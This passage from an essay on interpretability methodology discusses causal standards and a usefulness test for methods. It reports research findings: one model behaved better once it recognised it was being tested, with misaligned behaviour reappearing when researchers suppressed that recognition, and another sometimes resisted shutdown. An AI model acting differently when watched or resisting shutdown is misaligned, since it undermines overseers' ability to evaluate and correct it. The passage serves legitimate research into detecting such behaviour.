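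Another objection is that strict causal standards may be impossible to meet. Nobody can check every pathway in a large language model, and Joshi and colleagues concede that guarantees at the top of Pearl's ladder are exceptionally hard to obtain. But authors can disclose an assumption without proving it. If they can't rule out other circuits, they can write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit". Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, which seems likely if reviewers check only that the section exists.

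### Usefulness as the test

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that methods should be judged by whether they help with a task that matters. Nanda (2025) also presented this argument in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It came to think that it had learned little about whether they were useful from improving their reconstruction scores, and much more from trying them on practical tasks.

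One of its examples is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with test recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. In another case, Google DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. They read its written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, so the researchers did not need to examine its internals.

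Testing for usefulness catches explanations that are true but no more help than a simpler method, which the other rules miss. The other rules are still needed. The 8 per cent is informative only if subtracting the direction removed the model's suspicion and didn't make it misbehave for some other reason, and checking that takes the same controls as any other intervention. Joshi and colleagues add that success on one task is a guide to success on the next only if the method has found something that holds beyond the first.

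Google DeepMind's team sees this risk too, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team also accepts a falsifiable prediction about a model as a suitable task, which is close to what Leavitt and Morcos ask for.

People disagree more sharply about how long to explore without a task in mind. The team aims to know within about two weeks whether a direction is working. One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. The team grants that the most important insights may come from undirected research, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team expects researchers to do too much because they enjoy it.
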